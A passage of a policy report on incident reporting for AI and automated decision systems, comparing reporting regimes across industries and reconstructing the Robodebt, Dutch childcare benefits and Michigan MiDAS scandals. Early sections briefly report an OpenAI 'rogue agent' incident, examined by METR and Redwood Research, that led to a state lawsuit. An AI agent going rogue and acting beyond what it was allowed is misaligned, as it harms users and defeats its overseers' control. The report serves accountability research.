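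Cruise noticed the crash at once and filed its report on time, but left out the crucial fact. A regulator that only counted reports and checked deadlines would have found nothing wrong. The omission came to light because the car had recorded the crash on video. A benefits agency that left out half the people its software had harmed would be harder to catch, because no similar recording would exist. The penalties show that a regulator can punish a misleading report once it gets the full facts from elsewhere, but not how many other reports were misleading.

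### Databases that depend on the press

Private groups also run public databases of AI incidents, which rely heavily on news stories and volunteers. The OpenAI case, for example, is *Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database. Editors can record only incidents that have been made public, so they will include a famous company's rogue agent but miss a woman losing her benefits because of a duplicate payslip. A rise in entries may reflect more harm or more news coverage of AI.

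Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but find that they often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not the companies that hold the logs. By comparison, a US database of dam failures includes records from federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations. None of the AI databases can order a correction, and Wei and Heim doubt that they can hold companies to account beyond making harm better known.

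### Punishment or candour

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. They found that a system can aim to punish those responsible for harm or to help everyone learn from it, but few do both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer their mistakes. They advise considering a separate system for each purpose.

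Aviation has the most successful system for learning from incidents. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

Copying the design of aviation's reporting system was not enough in rail. The US rail regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. In aviation, the industry was involved early and the regulator worked closely with companies and unions. AI companies compete fiercely, share little about their models and have few unionised staff, so Wei and Heim are unsure whether a system like aviation's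 would suit them.

Mandatory reporting does not depend on goodwill, but companies look for gaps in the definitions. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the decryption key, according to work by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. Carmakers similarly exploited vague rules on which safety documents they had to hand over, and one denied a defect that later led it to recall cars.

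SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, as a system meant for learning would, but companies must file them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to McGuireWoods. A cautious company might therefore report only what the law clearly requires, which is currently very little. Wei and Heim suggest voluntary channels alongside mandatory ones, so that users, employees and outside experts can report near misses and smaller harms.

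Wei and Heim base their recommendations on case studies of US industries chosen because they have robust reporting systems. They did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they leave open whether another policy would prevent more harm.

### After the report arrives

Incident reports help only if someone acts on them, and there is much less evidence about that step than about reporting itself. Perhaps the best evidence comes from Kesari's work on data breaches, which measured harm to the public rather than the number of reports filed. When states required companies to notify the attorney general of a breach, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 percent. In states that closed the encryption loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. However, the improvement may have come from companies tightening their security to avoid having to report,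 rather than from anything officials did with the reports. The effect also may not carry over to automated decisions, where people often don't know that software has harmed them.

None of these sources measures how long organisations take to stop a faulty decision system, how many of the people harmed they trace, or how often the same fault returns. Gomez and colleagues' flowchart ends once an incident has been labelled. NHTSA's crash figures and the FDA's device reports describe what went wrong, but researchers have to look elsewhere to find out what the company did next.

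Even for the OpenAI incident, which outside experts examined closely, there is no full independent account of the company's response. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to records covering 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed at the company's request not to examine how well its safeguards, investigation and fix had worked. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The lawsuit may force the company to disclose what its staff knew in May and what they did about it.

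## Three benefit scandals reconstructed by public inquiries

Public inquiries can trace a faulty decision system from the early warnings through to the repayments, because officials have to testify and hand over their emails. Inquiries, audits and court cases have reconstructed, in varying detail, Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and MiDAS, an unemployment benefits system in Michigan. In each case an agency wrongly accused thousands of people of owing it money or of cheating.

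Governments order inquiries into disasters, so these cases can show how safeguards fail but not how often. If caseworkers had stopped Robodebt during its pilot, a royal commission would have had nothing to investigate. Inquiries also work with hindsight, and a memo now known to be right may have been one of dozens on an official's desk at the time.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia reduces some benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services looked for past overpayments by comparing the earnings people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the royal commission's overview of how the scheme worked:

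1. Software found a difference between the two figures.
2. A letter told the person to go online and explain it.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
4. Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the software recorded a debt. It could also add a 10 percent penalty.

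Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (in work, no claim) | Last 13 fortnights (out of work, on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
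| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | No claim | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

The man declared his earnings truthfully and owes nothing. The software would claim 13 × $450 = $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty.

Averaging would give the wrong result even if he had claimed the benefit all year. He would have been due nothing in the 13 fortnights when he worked and $500 in each of the other 13, or $6,500 in total. On averaged earnings he would be due $50 in all 26 fortnights, or $1,300, so the software would calculate a false debt of $5,200. The benefit cannot fall below zero, so high earnings in one fortnight do not cancel out a fortnight with none.

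Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to a report for the royal commission that its author summarised on Austaxpolicy. Averaging is accurate for someone with the same pay every fortnight, and it can also hide a real overpayment.

Human Services had good reason to expect errors. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure counts every difference, however small, so it doesn't mean 95 percent of people owed nothing.

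### How the Dutch and Michigan systems worked

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score claims for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Separately, an anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them.

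The largest debts came from how the authority interpreted the law. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the fees could lose the whole year's benefit. If a year of childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, a mother who had paid €900 of her €1,000 share could have to repay all €9,000.

Michigan launched MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that the software spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. They also alleged that it sent people a questionnaire and treated them as fraudsters if they didn't reply within ten days.

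Many people may never have seen the questions. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a trade union federation's account, says the computer sent messages to obscure online accounts, often months later. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a $10,000 bill. Government Technology reports that the state also garnished wages and seized tax refunds.

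### Dates, people and money

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 by hand; September 2016 fully online | Risk model from 2013; the strict repayment rule is older | October 2013 |
| Early documented warning | Late 2014: government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | March 2017: a legal adviser at the tax authority says it should compensate one group of parents | April 2015: backlog of appeals peaks above 26,000 |
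| Outside findings | March 2017: tribunal rules averaging unlawful; April 2017: Ombudsman accepts the debts as accurate | August 2017: National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families | February 2016: state audit |
| Halt | 19 November 2019 | October 2019: top administrative court drops the strict rule | Autumn 2015: agency says staff will check fraud findings |
| Warning to halt | About 5 years | About 2 years 7 months | About 6 months; 2 years from launch |
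| People affected | About 381,000 received refunds | More than 40,000 recognised by 2025 | Estimates from 20,000 to 40,000 |
| Repaid or cancelled | A$746 million refunded, A$1.751 billion in debts cancelled | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | About US$21 million refunded by 2017 |
| Further compensation | A$112 million paid in 2022; A$475 million approved in June 2026 | Further payments for parents with larger losses | US$20 million settlement in 2022 |
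| Still open | Individual assessments, with payments from mid-2028 | Thousands of claims still in progress in 2025 | Agency announced in 2023 that it would replace the system |

The times from warning to halt are not directly comparable. Robodebt's is measured from written legal advice, and MiDAS's from a symptom that anyone watching the appeals could have seen. Counting from an earlier warning would lengthen the Dutch interval. Of the three warnings in the table, only Robodebt's came before launch, so acting on it would have prevented all the harm.

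In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing that the Robodebt plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention income averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading colleagues in another department while they prepared that proposal.

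Later warnings were not much more effective. A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 said that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion on 24 September 2019, but the responsible minister did not hear of it until 29 October. The government announced the halt eight weeks after receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion.

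### What the human reviewers checked

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer opened the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay records. Officers did this for about 20,000 of roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Human Services planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. The department saved money by no longer asking employers for pay records and leaving people to find their own, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier.

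The scheme also discouraged people from talking to staff. The first letters deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, about 60 percent of people had not responded at all, which meant that averaging would become the normal method rather than the last resort officials later described. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging for 76 percent of people who had been through the online system.

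Staff remained part of the process. In 2017, after many newspaper stories about false debts, a minister restored a manual step before averaging. Averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 percent of debts over the following three financial years. The officer doing this step could check whether someone had replied, but the rule still allowed averaging if they had not. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She told her managers in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The royal commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with her concerns.

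Dutch officials reviewed the claims that the model scored as risky. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, the system did not show them why a claim had a high score. They therefore lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. But knowing more about the score would not have helped a mother who was €100 short, because officials treated full repayment as a legal requirement.

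Only Michigan provides a rough comparison of decisions made with and without people. In May 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5 percent of the old fraud findings it had reviewed that year. By its final count that August, the agency had reversed 85 percent of about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part.

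Human involvement was therefore associated with about half the error rate, though playing "some part" in a case may have meant as little as sending a letter. Cases were not assigned to staff at random, and staff may have handled those with stronger evidence. The agency also judged its own decisions, after intense public criticism. Even if staff accounted for the whole difference, they still approved thousands of false accusations.

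### Why the Ombudsman accepted the debts

Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was the closest Robodebt had to an independent auditor. His office opened an investigation within months of the full launch. In its April 2017 report, the office criticised the confusing letters, poor telephone service and automatic penalty, and Human Services accepted all eight recommendations. But the office was also satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time.

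The worked example shows how little that finding means. The software had the man's correct annual income, and it correctly divided that by 26 and applied the benefit formula. An auditor who compared the software with its business rules would find no error. The fault was using an annual total to decide what the man had earned in a particular fortnight, which the law did not allow without further evidence.

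The department's success rate had the same weakness. About 80 percent of people who received a letter ended up with a debt, but this figure was poor evidence of accuracy because it counted every false debt created by averaging as a success. Critics called the other 20 percent an error rate. Officials objected, and the figure was indeed a poor measure of error, since the department sent the letters only to ask about a discrepancy.

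Officials also deceived the Ombudsman. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, at first withheld the 2014 legal advice and supplied newer advice that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for the older document, officials sent it but falsely said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

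Deception is only part of the explanation, though. The Ombudsman's office received the 2014 advice before publishing its report, and the royal commission considered the explanation that came with it senseless as well as untrue. An auditor more confident in its own legal judgement might have asked for an independent opinion.

Ministers and officials then cited the report for two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which made the scheme harder to stop. In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section that raised doubts about legality but removed it after the head of Human Services objected. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations, seven months before the government gave up averaging. The claim could be accurate, since clearer letters were progress on the recommendations, but they did nothing about the false debts.

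The Dutch National Ombudsman reached the right conclusion in 2017 and recommended compensation for the families it had studied. The tax authority did not start paying them until the end of 2019. In Michigan, the auditors' first report came out after the agency had promised human checks, so the report can't have caused that change, although auditors had been working before then.

### Appeals that fixed one case at a time

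Australian tribunals caught the error in a number of cases, setting aside debts because averaging alone could not show what a person had earned. These cases covered only people who appealed, so the rulings can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they were a strong sign that the department's legal argument was weak. In one case, a tribunal found averaging unlawful on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report.

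Human Services obeyed each ruling for the person who had appealed and carried on averaging everyone else's income. Several things made this possible:

- The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not cite them.
- Human Services did not appeal the key rulings. An appeal would have gone to a higher level, where the case would have become public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.
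- It was supposed to refer significant rulings to Social Services but rarely did so until mid-2018.
- Its head of appeals received summaries of the cases but did not seek legal advice on what they meant for the scheme.

The department used a similar tactic in the Federal Court. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. This corrected her debt but also protected the scheme. Later that year, a second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained the court's declaration against averaging.

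These records would have been more useful if someone had grouped them by reason. If a department loses 20 appeals because a tribunal rejects its method, the problem affects every open case, whereas 20 losses because people found old payslips may be unrelated. Gomez and colleagues found the same defect in reporting rules that assess each incident alone.

Dutch parents had less help from the courts. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, upheld the strict repayment rule for years. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation and allowed the tax authority to reclaim part of a benefit instead of all of it. The court later acknowledged that it had kept the old interpretation too long. Unlike an unpublished ruling on one Australian debt, the new interpretation applied across the whole system at once, because lower courts and the tax authority had to follow it.

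In Michigan the appeals system became overloaded. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports audit figures showing that judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of non-fraud cases. A lawyer described travelling to fraud hearings only to learn that the case had been dismissed. Those claimants got the right result, but after taking time off work, and the agency had no hearing to learn from.

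### Faults of the software and faults of the rule

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a careful person applying the same rule would have made the same mistake. Averaging produced false debts even when people did it by hand. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff used the new method manually on about 100,000 discrepancies. The reversed burden of proof and the penalty were also policy choices.

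Robodebt also had software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It also failed to match different versions of an employer's name and so counted the same earnings twice, much like the duplicate payslip in the housing benefit example. A caseworker with both records on screen could have corrected these errors, but fixing all of them would have left the income averaging in place.

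Automation made it possible to plan an almost fortyfold increase in reviews, from 20,000 to 783,000 a year. No department could have hired enough officers to do that many properly. The old process was slow partly because officers collected the evidence that the law required.

In the Dutch affair, the strict repayment rule would have ruined families no matter who or what applied it. The model's use of nationality was a separate fault that affected who came under scrutiny. Removing nationality might have spread the false accusations more evenly without reducing any family's debt. Human prejudice also played a part, since the anti-fraud team's investigations did not depend on the model.

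MiDAS is harder to classify because the agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with data imported from the old mainframe. A clerk could also have followed a rule that treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. But fraud requires intent, and a clerk who phoned the claimant might have learned that she had never opened the message.

Testers who planted errors would catch duplicated earnings, but they would miss income averaging if they took the department's own rule as the right answer. A policy limited to machine learning, such as the US memorandum M-25-21, would not have covered Robodebt, because the scheme's central calculation was a division.

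### Repayment after the halt

The Australian government could refund the false debts fairly quickly because it knew whom it had charged. It announced refunds in 2020, and people did not have to prove that averaging was unlawful in their own case. Compensation for the harm has taken much longer. A first settlement paid about $112 million in 2022, but the claimants' lawyers reopened it after the royal commission uncovered evidence they had not seen.

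The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share an additional $475 million in compensation. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

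Under the settlement described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), most people who had paid an averaged debt could expect a fixed sum of $750 to $1,750. People with medical evidence of an injury, such as a psychiatric illness, could receive up to $50,000 through individual claims. Relatives could claim for their own psychiatric illness if the debts had contributed to a family member's death. The royal commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide. The proposed payment to the company funding the lawsuit was $71.25 million, or 15 percent of the compensation.

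Anyone who did not register in time gets nothing from the new fund. There are about a third as many claimants as people who received refunds, although the groups differ because people who never paid their debt could also register. Some people who did not register may have suffered no further loss, while others may have moved, distrusted another official letter or found the forms too burdensome. The total payout therefore doesn't measure the share of the harm Australia has repaired.

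The Dutch government promised €30,000 in compensation to each recognised parent before it knew how many there were, and about 70,000 people had applied by 2025. Checking each applicant's history took years. Michigan fought claims for damages until its supreme court allowed them in 2022, and settled soon afterwards. In both places, refunding penalties did not reverse bankruptcies or restore lost homes.

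### Reforms and the evidence that they work

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address particular failures. It said Cabinet proposals should include any legal advice on whether a plan needs new legislation. Agencies should identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal should publish those rulings. Officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The commission also asked the government to consider having a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

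The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, 56 by its count, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that agencies had implemented the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman, and that these "should be sufficient" to prevent the same corrupt conduct. This is a judgement about design effectiveness. Progress on a general law on automated decisions has been slower, and Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

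An auditor could easily test the tribunal reform by picking 50 recent rulings that reject an agency's method and checking how many reached the head of the department, how long that took and whether the agency changed its treatment of people who had not appealed. Publishing the rulings makes this test possible but does not ensure that anyone acts on them.

The Netherlands added a hardship clause to its benefits law in 2020 and later gave its data protection authority a role in coordinating algorithm oversight. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar affair could happen. The Court of Audit's survey that year found gaps that support this warning.

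Michigan's reforms have faced the most outside testing, and the results are discouraging. The agency began requiring staff to verify fraud findings, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that auditors wanted it to explain accusations better. A follow-up in 2020 found that the agency still could not answer its phones properly, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020). A later audit, covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time because it had programmed its software incorrectly. Claimants had little reason to appeal a penalty that was too small, so the error could continue until an auditor recalculated the amounts.
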